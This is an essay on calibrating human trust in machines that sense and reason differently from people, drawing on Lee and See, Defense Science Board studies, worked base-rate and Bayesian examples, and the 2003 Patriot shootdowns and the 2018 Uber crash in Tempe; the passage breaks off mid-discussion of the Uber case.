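# Trust calibration in human-machine teams when the machine senses and reasons differently from people

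## Trust, reliance and calibration in teams of people and machines

A human-machine team consists of at least one person and at least one machine that work towards a shared objective and depend on each other to reach it. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, add that the two have to work together repeatedly, each responding to the other's input, so a one-off question to a chatbot doesn't count. A radiologist and the program that reads the same scans every morning are a team in this sense, and so are a drone that navigates for itself and the crew that supervises it. The person who works directly with the machine is the operator. The commander decides whether to use the machine and how, and answers for the result, often without ever touching the controls. (In a hospital that might be the head of radiology.)

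The Defense Science Board (2016), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, listed obstacles to trust in human-machine teams in its *Summer Study on Autonomy*. The first is the machine's lack of "human-analog sensing and thinking". A machine that has different sensors and data from its human teammates may be working on "different contextual assumptions of the operational environment". If it uses neural pattern recognition or numerical optimisation, it may also reach decisions from its data in a way quite unlike a person's.

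A contextual assumption is something a teammate takes for granted about the situation when interpreting data. Suppose an infrared camera picks up a group of people on a hillside at three in the morning. Its software flags the group because engineers tuned it on data from a region where almost nobody but smugglers is out at that hour. The soldier at the screen knows that shepherds in this valley move their flocks at night. The soldier accepts that there are people on the hill but disagrees with the software's assumption about who they are likely to be.

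A conflict like this does not show who is right. The soldier has local knowledge that the software lacks, but on another night the machine may have the better information. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study for the US Air Force's research laboratory, warns that people may distrust a system that performs perfectly well because it acts on a broader range of information than they have. An operator who always sided with the machine would be wrong about the shepherds, but one who always overruled it would be wrong when it had the better information. The Defense Science Board holds that too much or too little trust leads people to misapply these systems. The practical problem is therefore to match trust to what the machine can do, which requires defining trust carefully.

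### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

One of the most cited definitions, from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), describes trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trustworthiness is how well the machine actually performs a given task under given conditions. Reliance is what the person does with the machine's output, whether they follow it, check it or override it.

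Trust, trustworthiness and reliance can be at different levels when a driver uses a navigation app. Last month the app sent her down a closed road, and she has thought poorly of it since, so her trust is low. But it picks a good route on nineteen trips out of twenty, so its trustworthiness for this task is high. Today she is in a city she doesn't know, with no map and no time to stop, and she follows every turn it gives, so her reliance is total. Her brother thinks the same app is excellent but never opens it, because he knows the way.

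Lee and See explain such gaps with a causal chain taken from social psychology. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust then shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and people act on that intention if circumstances allow. Trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it, because workload, the operator's confidence in her own skill, and the time and effort needed to switch the machine on also matter. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) describe gaps between trust and reliance in both directions. Some people report trusting a system but don't use it. In one cross-cultural study, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet shifted their judgements about as much on advice from either.

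Some philosophers argue that trust requires a trustee capable of goodwill or of answering to a commitment, so a person can rely on a machine but cannot trust it. Everett and colleagues reply that even if this is correct, people treat machines as things they can trust, and how people act as a result is a separate question. Participants in one preprint found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon". The reply seems good enough for an operator's purposes.

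Lee and See say an operator's trust can rest on knowledge of a machine's performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). The Defense Science Board's worry bears most directly on process. An operator who cannot follow how a machine gets from data to answer can still go by its track record and its designers' intent, but she has lost one basis for trust. Lee and See cite research on trust between people which found that trust with a single basis was volatile.

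### Calibration, resolution and specificity

In *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022) trace trust calibration to a 1987 paper by Muir, who wrote that a human supervisor must learn to match their trust to the machine's trustworthiness and then use the machine accordingly. Lee and See turned this into a graph, with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. The area above the diagonal represents over-trust, and the area below it represents under-trust, which Lee and See call "distrust". On this graph, calibration is how close a person's trust is to the diagonal.

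Lee and See add two further measures of how well trust fits capability. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. It is poor if the machine's capability varies widely but the operator's trust changes only slightly. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the machine and to the right moment. An operator who trusts a drone's navigation but doubts its target recognition shows functional specificity. If she also trusts its camera less when fog comes in and more when the fog lifts, she shows temporal specificity.

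The usual terms for the results of poorly calibrated trust, misuse and disuse, come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). Misuse is over-reliance on a machine, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting a machine that could have helped. Lee and See give examples of both. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. As an example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

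False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley put much of the blame on designers who ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs in 10 of every 10,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99% of faults while sounding wrongly on only 1% of healthy checks. It will sound correctly about 10 times and wrongly about 100 times, so about ten out of eleven alarms will be false even though the detector is good by most standards. An operator who starts to ignore the alarm is right that it is usually false, but she will also ignore it when the fault is real.

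Misuse and disuse describe reliance, and trust is only one of their causes. Parasuraman and Riley also list workload and how prominently the machine displays its state. They add an earlier cause, which they call abuse, in which designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, without considering how well a person can do it.

### Right on average, wrong by day and by night

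Suppose a machine identifies vehicles correctly 95% of the time by day and 65% of the time at night, and an operator works with it on 100 day cases and 100 night cases. The machine is right 80% of the time overall, and the operator trusts it at 80% on every case. Her trust is right on average, but she under-trusts the machine by 15 points on every day case and over-trusts it by 15 points on every night case. Her trust has no resolution, because it stays the same while the machine's accuracy differs by 30 points between day and night.

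How much harm this does depends on how accurate she is without the machine. Say she identifies 75% of vehicles correctly on her own, day or night. Since she rates the machine at 80%, she always follows it, and the team makes 40 errors in 200 cases (5 by day, 35 at night). If her trust had matched the machine's capability in each condition, she would have used it by day and her own eyes at night, and the team would have made 30 errors. If she is instead right 85% of the time on her own and still rates the machine at 80%, she never follows it and makes 30 errors. Following it only by day would have reduced that to 20. The same level of trust, correct on average, therefore produces misuse at night in one operator and disuse by day in another.

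Resolution can matter more than calibration here. An operator who trusted the machine at 85% by day and 55% at night would be badly calibrated if its actual accuracy were ten points higher in both cases. But if her own accuracy were 75%, she would still rely on the machine by day and on herself at night, which is the best she can do by choosing between them.

In some situations, calibration matters little. If the operator's own accuracy fell from 95% to 65% at night along with the machine's, she would do equally well following either. The National Academies point out that calibration stops mattering when the person's and the machine's performance are highly correlated, and they cite conflicting results on whether better calibration alone improves a team's performance. They also note that relying on a machine that does a task worse than a person would may be sensible if it frees the person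 for something more important. A commander with one operator and six screens might accept some extra night errors for that reason.

Trust calibration is easily confused with calibrated confidence, which is a property of the machine's stated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are correct. This property doesn't depend on whether anyone looks at the numbers. Suppose a machine gives its daytime answers 95% and its night answers 65%, and is right at those rates. Its confidence is calibrated, but an operator who ignores the display and trusts every answer at 80% gains nothing from it. An operator can also have well-calibrated trust in a machine that displays no probabilities, having learned from experience to doubt it after dark.

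Calibrated confidence can also be as uninformative as flat trust. A machine that gave 80% confidence to every answer, day and night, would pass the test over the 200 cases. Cancro and colleagues likewise point out that 99% accuracy in testing does not help a person decide whether the case in front of them is the one in a hundred that the machine gets wrong, or whether it resembles the test cases at all.

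### How studies measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so researchers have to infer it from things they can measure. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) sort these measures into self-report, behaviour and physiological signals. They caution that their review covers one operator supervising automation, and that human-autonomy teams have been found to differ from such pairs, so the methods may need to be adapted for teams.

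Self-report is by far the most common way to measure trust. Researchers ask people to rate statements such as "I trust the system" on a numbered scale, usually after the task. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of trust in humanlike machines, found 46 studies that used only self-report and 7 that used objective measures. Kohn and colleagues object that self-report reduces an attitude that shifts with time and context to a simple value. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two established scales whose items agreed with one another very well (.89 and .95, where 1 is perfect), but it still warns that ratings after the event may miss how trust changed while people worked. For example, the operator of the day-and-night machine would say 80% if asked at the end of her shift, and she would look perfectly calibrated.

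Questionnaires about a person's general disposition can be more misleading. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh and colleagues in which, when the machine's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while the others caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, though they offer this only as an idea worth testing.

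Behaviour is closer to what a commander cares about, but it measures reliance rather than trust. A programmer may accept an AI assistant's suggestion because she trusts the assistant, or because she plans to test the code anyway. For this reason, *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) used a survey and written answers rather than counting how much AI-written code programmers accepted.

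Agreement rates also don't establish reliance, because when operator and machine both identify a truck, the operator may not have relied on the machine. Override rates are little better, because they don't distinguish overriding mistakes from overriding correct answers. Suppose the day-and-night machine gets 40 of its 200 answers wrong and the operator overrides 40, a rate of 20%. With that same rate, she could have rejected all 40 wrong answers and no correct ones, or she could have overridden at random, rejecting about 32 correct answers and catching only about 8 mistakes.

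Researchers can also measure where people look, how often they check the machine, and how many of its failures they catch. These measures come closest to capturing the lapses behind accidents like the Royal Majesty's. But infrequent checking doesn't prove over-trust, since a machine that is right 95% of the time needs less checking than one that is right 65% of the time, and a busy operator may check rarely however much she trusts it. Researchers can also record physiological signals, such as skin conductance or brain activity, from moment to moment without interrupting the work. This usually requires special hardware, though, as *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020) points out, and researchers still have to show that the signals reflect trust.

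The newest studies try to measure whether people relied on the machine appropriately. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched the literature from 2018 to 2025 and found 22 experiments that did this with objective measures. Ten of them score only the final decision. They count a person as over-reliant if she ends up with the machine's wrong answer, and under-reliant if she rejects its right answer. She therefore counts as over-reliant even if she had made the same mistake before seeing the machine's advice.

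Another ten use a stricter method. The participant decides alone, sees the machine's answer, and then decides again. The method counts only cases in which exactly one of the two initial answers was right. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the participant switches to the machine's answer when it was right and their own was wrong. Relative self-reliance is the share in which they keep their own answer when it was right and the machine's was wrong. A participant who scores high on both can tell good advice from bad, which an agreement rate cannot show.

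This is a clear improvement, but it leaves problems for anyone interested in operators and commanders. In 20 of the 22 experiments the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, and in 7 the AI was simulated. Raees and Papangelis also find little work on how reliance develops over time. Another problem is that these measures are based on how each decision turned out. An operator who follows the day-and-night machine on all 100 day cases will accept 5 wrong answers. Scoring by the final decision counts all 5 against her, and the stricter method counts only those where her own first answer was right. Yet she is only 75% accurate on her own, so she could hardly have made a better choice than to follow the machine by day.

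The two-step procedure works poorly for some teams because the person must first make a judgement without the machine. A radiologist can do this, since she and the program look at the same scan. But an operator whose machine monitors a dark hillside in infrared may have nothing to base a first judgement on.

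## Does a machine have to think like a person to be trusted well?

An operator who can't see what her machine sees has to judge it in some other way. With a human colleague, she could do the obvious thing and ask herself what she would do in his place. The Defense Science Board's worry about machines that sense and think differently from people is best read as a worry that this method will fail. The Board gives the point two sentences in a chapter on trust and doesn't quite state this argument, so the reader has to supply part of it.

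### The argument and its unstated steps

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The machine may have different sensors and data from its human teammates. (Stated.)
2. It may therefore be working on different assumptions about the context. (Stated.)
3. Its algorithms may also reach a decision in a very different way from a person. (Stated.)
4. People predict what a teammate will do partly by supposing that the teammate thinks as they do. (Implicit.)
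5. So people may predict such a machine wrongly, and trust it too much or too little. (Implicit.)

The Board warns against both over-trust and under-trust but doesn't explain how the difference leads to either. It introduces the barriers as things that may undercut a system's competence, reliability and integrity. This could also mean that a machine that gets the context wrong is simply less trustworthy, and that an operator is right to trust it less. The conclusion that people will misjudge the machine follows only with the premise about prediction.

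A machine could think exactly like a person and still face most of the other barriers the Board lists: poor awareness of its own state and surroundings; behaviour that teammates cannot easily observe, predict, redirect or audit; weak mutual understanding of goals; ineffective interfaces; and learning that changes what the machine can do after testers have approved it.

Danks (2017), a philosopher and psychologist, argues for the premise about prediction in *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*. He starts from the observation that people often surprise one another and trust one another anyway. His wife can't foresee exactly how he will drive, but she trusts him to drive safely because she knows how he reasons behind the wheel. He argues that this kind of understanding comes easily because people all reason in roughly the same way and differ mainly in their beliefs, desires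 and experiences. They continually infer the reasons for one another's actions, largely by assuming that other people think as they do.

The same habit can mislead people about a machine. Most drivers who see a ball in the road slow down, because a child may be running after it. A passenger in a self-driving car would expect the car to be ready to stop too. But the car might register the ball only as an obstacle and swerve round it without slowing. Until then it may have driven just as she would have, so Danks thinks people can't learn why a car acts as it does simply by watching it drive.

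The ball example is a thought experiment, and Danks reports no measurements of how often people misjudge machines in this way. It also shows less than it seems to, because the passenger needs the car to behave as she expects in the situations that matter, and thinking like her is only one way for it to do that. If engineers trained the car to slow down for balls, her prediction would come true even if nothing in the software corresponded to the thought of a child.

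The passenger over-trusts the car because she doesn't realise how differently it works, but people who do realise this may trust a machine too little. *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), a study from the office of the US Air Force's chief scientist, restates the Board's barrier as a user's worry. When a machine solves a problem in a way that is nothing like a person's, people worry that the method is faulty or that nobody has validated it.

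### Knowing what it will do and knowing why

In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) apply the idea to autonomous weapons. They distinguish trust based only on predictability or reliability, which suits any artefact, from interpersonal trust, which depends on understanding a partner's values, beliefs and dispositions. Their slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, call these "thin" and "thick" trust. Thin trust means knowing what the other party will do, and it works only in known contexts. Thick trust means knowing why they will do it, so it can carry over to new contexts.

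Soldiers need only thin trust in their weapons and vehicles, but they need thick trust in each other because battlefield conditions change quickly and no training can cover them all. Thin trust in an autonomous weapon is hard because the weapon can do something new even in a familiar setting, and thick trust is hard because it has no human beliefs or desires for a soldier to understand. Roff and Danks conclude, paradoxically, that more autonomy means less trust, at least for weapons of the near future.

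The Board's premises threaten these two kinds of trust to different degrees. A different sensor does little harm to thin trust as long as the operator can tell when it works well. If a camera performs badly in fog, she can see the fog and learn the pattern, as she would with any tool. Thin trust is harder to maintain when accuracy depends on something she can't see. Suppose rocks still warm after a hot day look like people in an infrared image. The camera may then be accurate one evening and inaccurate on another that looks identical to her, and she won't be able to see why her predictions failed.

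When a machine and its user make different assumptions about the context, this mostly damages thick trust. If software treats every group on a hillside at three in the morning as smugglers, the soldier at the screen could predict after a week what it will flag. But the soldier may still be wrong about the reason, and might, for example, think a flag means the software has detected weapons and rely on a judgement it did not make.

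An unfamiliar algorithm also mainly damages thick trust. A route planner that runs the same calculation on the same inputs will usually return the same route, even if the calculation would look strange to a driver. Her inability to follow the calculation matters only when the inputs are new, because she then has no past cases to go by. The Board's argument is therefore strong for machines that have to deal with new situations and much weaker for machines that do one job in the same conditions every day.

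### Building machines that approach problems as people do

Zacharias and colleagues propose building machines that approach and solve problems much as a proficient person would, which they call cognitive congruence. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), the first volume of the same series, anticipated this idea by proposing to base a machine's internal model of its situation on research into how people keep track of their own.

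They explain congruence by how people interpret what they perceive. A commuter takes a traffic jam to mean that she will be late for work, but on her way to dinner she would take the same jam to mean that she will be late for dinner. She interprets the jam within a different frame, which is a remembered template for a familiar kind of situation. The upper levels of a frame hold what is always true of such situations, and the lower levels have slots for the details of the present one. A person and a machine are congruent when they interpret their data within the same frame.

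Congruence in this sense doesn't require the same sensors. Zacharias and colleagues allow for a person and a machine that detect different but correlated signs of the same outcome. For example, a lookout who hears an engine and a radar that picks up an echo could both indicate an approaching boat. A person and a machine with a common frame may even reach different conclusions from unrelated evidence, though they then have a conflict to resolve. To be congruent, the machine on the hillside would need software that includes the valley's night-time customs, but it could keep its infrared camera.

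Where congruence isn't achievable, Zacharias and colleagues ask for transparency, meaning that people should be able to follow the machine's reasoning and trace its decisions, even if they would have reasoned differently. They cite research suggesting that people trust a machine more when they understand its decision process accurately, though more trust isn't necessarily better-calibrated trust. Some of this research concerns the Auto Ground Collision Avoidance System, which steers an F-16 away from the ground when a crash is imminent.

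Congruence could also be hard to achieve. Danks points out that machine learning made enormous gains over two decades because engineers did not require their programs to work as people do. He says that making self-driving cars interpretable in human terms would take a massive change in how developers build them. Congruence might also leave the team catching fewer mistakes, since a machine that makes different mistakes from its operator can catch some of hers. Zacharias and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to define exactly what a frame is and how a person and a machine could share one. Their case for congruence rests on theories of how people make meaning, not on trials that compared more and less congruent machines.

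### A dog, a display, a chess engine and an imitator

If people could trust only partners that sense and think as they do, they couldn't trust a search dog. The dog works mainly by smell, and nobody supposes that it reasons about a missing hiker as its handler does. The handler trusts it because she has trained with it for months and knows what its alerts look like and when it is tired. Roff and Danks see a possible model here. One of their three routes to trust in autonomous weapons is a specialised soldier who handles the system, by analogy with the handlers of military animals. (The other two are training the system together with the whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions, and changing how armed forces develop and buy such systems so that everyone understands them.)

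But a dog has some things in common with its handler. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023), a review, argues that animals, unlike machines, share the experience of social life with people, and notes how sensitive dogs are to people's attitudes towards them. When a handler sees that her dog is frightened or eager to please, she can roughly predict what it will do next. Dogs are good evidence that people can trust a partner with very different senses, but weaker evidence that they can trust one that is nothing like them.

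A sonar display is less like a person than a dog is, yet it is easier to trust. It is equipment in Roff and Danks's sense, so the operator needs to know only that a given echo reliably produces a given mark on the screen. The display doesn't depend on any assumption about who is likely to be in the area, because the operator does the interpreting. Different sensors create no conflict about context until the machine interprets what it senses. If the navy adds software that labels each contact as a whale or a submarine, the software will have a built-in assumption about how common submarines are in those waters, and the Board's worry will apply.

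A chess engine interprets and decides by comparing far more possible continuations than any player could. Players still trust it, with good reason. Danks describes a similar case in the board game Go, where DeepMind's program AlphaGo won its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 partly through a move that, he says, no human player would ever make. Unfamiliar reasoning does little harm in such games because the player and engine see the same board, with no hidden context to disagree about, the rules never change, and thousands of past games show how strong the engine is. Even so, a player who takes an engine's advice for one move and then has to continue alone may do worse than if she had chosen a weaker move that she understood.

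Some machines imitate human reasons but fail in ways that no person would. ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to simulate a psychoanalyst, used simple pattern matching and substitution, but Zacharias and colleagues recount that it fooled many of its "patients". A modern program might flag a truck and explain that the truck is riding low and must be heavily loaded. If the program works this way, an officer can expect it to spot an overloaded van as well. But if it flagged the truck because such trucks were common on that road in the training data, and generated the explanation separately, the officer will expect too much of it on any other road, whereas with no explanation she would at least have been unsure what to expect.

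*Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* warns that superficially human features, such as a voice or eye contact, lead people to expect the wrong things of a machine. Zacharias and colleagues likewise caution that users may overestimate a system that appears too human. Congruence with human thinking can therefore help only if it extends to the process that produces the machine's decisions. An operator can't establish that from the machine's explanations, even if they sound sensible.

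### Can a track record replace likeness?

The chess engine example suggests an objection to the whole argument, that people could ignore how a machine reasons and judge it by its results. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher whom Zacharias and colleagues quote, asked, "How important is the interpretability of your taxi driver?" Passengers know almost nothing about what their driver is thinking and still get where they are going.

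Research on US service members suggests that they too look at performance. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that their trust in AI partners depends on the machines' technical specifications, how effective they seem and regulatory oversight. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, on the same research, adds that they trust a machine more if it is highly precise, supervised by humans and used for non-lethal work. None of these factors concerns whether the machine thinks like a soldier. However, the factors that raise trust do not necessarily make that trust accurate.

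LeCun's taxi driver is an awkward example for his argument because the driver is human. A passenger who knows nothing else about the driver still assumes that he wants to stay alive, would brake for a child, and understands "the airport" to mean the one her flight leaves from. Zacharias and colleagues remark that the driver's reasoning starts to matter once he has taken a passenger to the wrong airport. The passenger's trust rests partly on his record, or that of taxi drivers in general, and partly on his likeness to her, which the objection was supposed to show was unnecessary.

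A machine's record is also limited to the conditions in which it was collected. Suppose testers try a vehicle-recognition program on 950 images from open desert, where it is right 98% of the time, and 50 images from towns, where it is right half the time. It gets 956 of the 1,000 images right, or 95.6%. On a mission where half the vehicles are in towns, the same program would be right only 74% of the time.

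An operator who knew that towns were the problem could deal with this by keeping separate records for desert and town. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* similarly argues that unreliability should affect how, when and where armed forces use such weapons but doesn't support a blanket conclusion about them. The operator therefore needs a way to know which conditions to separate.

A machine may not be able to alert its operator when its context changes. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks says that people are very good at building systems that are reliable in particular contexts, but that these systems are not necessarily good at identifying their context or detecting that it has changed. The operator then has to notice the change with her own senses and her own idea of what counts as a change. Danks mentions stop signs with pieces of tape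 on them, which the perception software in many autonomous vehicles classifies as speed limit signs. A human driver would still see a stop sign, so she would expect the car's long record of stopping to hold, even though the conditions are new for the software.

The main difficulty for the objection is that, to apply the machine's record to a new case, the operator has to decide which past cases the new one resembles. That decision is a prediction about how the machine will treat the new case, and unless she knows otherwise, she will assume that the machine treats cases alike when they look alike to her.

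The Board's suggestion for machines that learn has the same difficulty. It proposes giving human teammates a machine's training history, much as colleagues use a soldier's service history and rank to judge what to expect. Colleagues can infer a lot from a service history because they know roughly what a person learns from a winter in the mountains. They don't know this about a machine, so its history would have to spell out the conditions that affect its performance, including some that no person would think of. If the machine keeps learning in the field, parts of that history will also go out of date. As an alternative, the Board suggests that people and machines rehearse missions together, which would give the operator more recent experience, but only of the conditions they rehearsed.

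None of this means the machine has to think like a person. Danks tells Increment that to trust a system in a surprising situation, people need to know what it prioritises and what actions it has available. An engineer can know both about a machine that reasons unlike any person, just as a sonar technician can know why a display shows false echoes without imagining it as a person. Like thick trust between soldiers, this knowledge can give people grounds for predicting what will happen in conditions they haven't met before. Acquiring this knowledge takes more work than putting oneself in a colleague's place, and somebody has to do it for each combination of sensors, data and algorithm.

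## How different sensors and data lead to different assumptions about the situation

Part of that work is finding out what each side of the team can and cannot observe. The Defense Science Board doesn't explain how different sensors and data lead to different assumptions about the situation. Usually the data leave a gap, and each side fills it with what it expects to be there. This can happen in at least five ways.

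### Five routes to a different picture

Sensors may measure different physical quantities. A harbour radar measures how much radio energy an object reflects, while a lookout judges size by eye. A small wooden boat with a metal reflector on its mast can return a stronger echo than a bigger boat without one. Software that estimates size from the echo may therefore report a ship where the lookout sees a small boat. The radar has measured the echo correctly, but the software's assumption that strong echoes come from large vessels is wrong in this case.

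Even similar sensors can differ in coverage, resolution or delay. Suppose a satellite photographs a wildfire every six hours, and a program uses the latest image to predict where the fire will spread. A crew on a ridge can see that the fire crossed the road an hour ago, but the prediction won't reflect that until the next image arrives. However, the crew can see only one side of the ridge, while the image covers the whole fire.

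A person and a machine that learned from different data can have different expectations before either observes anything. Suppose engineers develop a program for assessing chest pain at a specialist hospital, where one in five patients with chest pain is having a heart attack. A village clinic then installs the program, but only one in fifty of its chest pain patients is having a heart attack. The program and the clinic's doctor may read the same ECG and still disagree, because the program expects heart attacks to be ten times as common as the doctor does.

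Sometimes only the person or only the machine can detect a fault or a deception. If someone transmits false satellite signals to a ship, its navigation software may place it two miles out to sea while the officer on the bridge can see a lighthouse close by. In fog, she would have nothing to compare the position with. Conversely, a pilot in cloud may feel level while the instruments show that the aircraft is banking. The Defense Science Board points out that commercial systems rarely face an intelligent opponent trying to defeat them, but many military systems will.

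Finally, people may know something that nobody has entered into the machine. For example, a route planner might send a delivery van down a street that residents have closed for a wedding. The neighbours all know about the wedding, but the software may not have a field for recording it.

### One aircraft, two starting points

Prior expectations can matter more than anything the person or the machine observes. Suppose an air-defence machine and an officer are both assessing an unidentified aircraft. The machine starts at a 30% chance that the aircraft is hostile, because 30% of the unidentified aircraft in its records were. It then matches the aircraft's radio emissions to a type the enemy flies, a match that is six times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one.

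The officer doesn't have that signal. She knows that friendly flights return by this corridor, so she starts with a 2% probability that the aircraft is hostile. She then sees it make a turn that is half as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each of them should update. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that the aircraft is hostile divided by the chance that it is not:

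odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the aircraft is hostile than if it is friendly. The machine's odds that the aircraft is hostile rise from 30/70 to 30/70 × 6, or about 2.6 to 1, a probability of 72%. The officer's fall from 2/98 to 2/98 × 0.5, or 1 to 98, a probability of about 1%.

The officer and the machine can try to resolve this disagreement by sharing what each has observed. The two observations are independent if, among hostile aircraft and separately among friendly ones, a signal match is equally common whether or not the aircraft turns. In that case, the officer can multiply their likelihood ratios to get 6 × 0.5 = 3. Together, the observations raise her starting estimate of 2% to about 6% and the machine's starting estimate of 30% to 56%.

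So the officer and the machine would still be 50 points apart after sharing all their observations, compared with 71 points before. If the machine had instead started at 2% and used only its own signal, it would have reached 11%, 10 points above the officer. The odds implied by their final judgements differ by a factor of 252, of which a factor of 21 comes from the starting assumptions and a factor of 12 from the observations. Any rule for merging the two judgements has to account for both sources of disagreement, because nobody can tell from 72% and 1% alone where each side started.

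All of this can happen when the machine is working correctly. Suppose it assesses 5,000 unidentified aircraft, 1,500 of them hostile, and finds a signal match for 60% of the hostile aircraft and 10% of the friendly ones. Of the 5,000 aircraft, 1,000 use the corridor, and only 20 of those are hostile.

| Where the aircraft is | Aircraft | Signal matches | Matches that are hostile | Share hostile |
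|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the corridor | 1,000 | 110 | 12 | 11% |
| Elsewhere | 4,000 | 1,140 | 888 | 78% |
| Everywhere | 5,000 | 1,250 | 900 | 72% |

The machine gives every match a 72% chance of being hostile, and 72% of the matches are hostile, so its confidence is calibrated overall. In the corridor, though, about nine in ten of the aircraft with that rating are friendly. An officer who checked the machine's overall record would not see this problem.

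The officer's starting point isn't always better. Her 2% is a good estimate only while friendly flights use the corridor and the enemy doesn't. If the air force moved the route that morning and nobody told her, she would be the one working from out-of-date information. An enemy who found out about the corridor would also have a good reason to fly down it.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks incoming missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry.

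The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming directly towards them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

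According to MIT Technology Review, the control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons, so the symbol was already an interpretation. The computer had compared the aircraft's flight profile and its failure to answer with criteria broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met those criteria as it began its descent. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

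The criteria also relied on friendly aircraft answering the query. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, that its crew didn't know about. The crew could use the procedure for flying with a failed IFF only if they knew it had failed. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

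The Patriot crew therefore accepted their machine's classification of the Tornado, although disagreeing with it might have saved the aircraft. They had too little information of their own to challenge what was on the screen. The board thought a better understanding of the wider picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft without a working IFF. More time might also have helped, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

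The Defense Science Board's task force on the Patriot (2005) describes a base-rate problem much like the one in the corridor. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the 30-day campaign, and the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, so there were more than 4,000 sorties for each missile engaged. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The task force concluded that largely automatic operation, by crews trained to trust the software, would suit heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

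Still, the task force judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, so the crews had some reason to trust it. Whether they trusted it too much depends on the classification. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by US units. Nine were against real ballistic missiles. The other two were against the Tornado and, in April, a US Navy F/A-18 that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The system was therefore right in nine of the ten engagements where it classified the target as a ballistic missile, and wrong in the only one where it classified the target as an anti-radiation missile. One case cannot give an error rate, but success against ballistic missiles was no evidence that the system could recognise anti-radiation missiles.

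Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had found that the Patriot misclassified aircraft and missiles, but that this was never included in operator training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air.

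The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all took the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. If all three groups relied on the same kind of radar data and the same software, their agreement added little evidence that the identification was correct, because the same error could have misled them all.

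### The Uber test car in Tempe

The software in an Uber test car put a pedestrian in several wrong categories within five seconds, much as the Patriot's computer had misclassified an aircraft. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, the car was driving itself with a human operator in the driver's seat when it struck and killed the pedestrian, a woman pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the events from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

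Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds the car's laser sensor detected her as an unknown object. The classification then switched several times between vehicle and unknown object, and later between bicycle and unknown object. Each time it changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and made a new prediction. It predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. A person who watched her for a few seconds would have seen someone walking steadily across the road.

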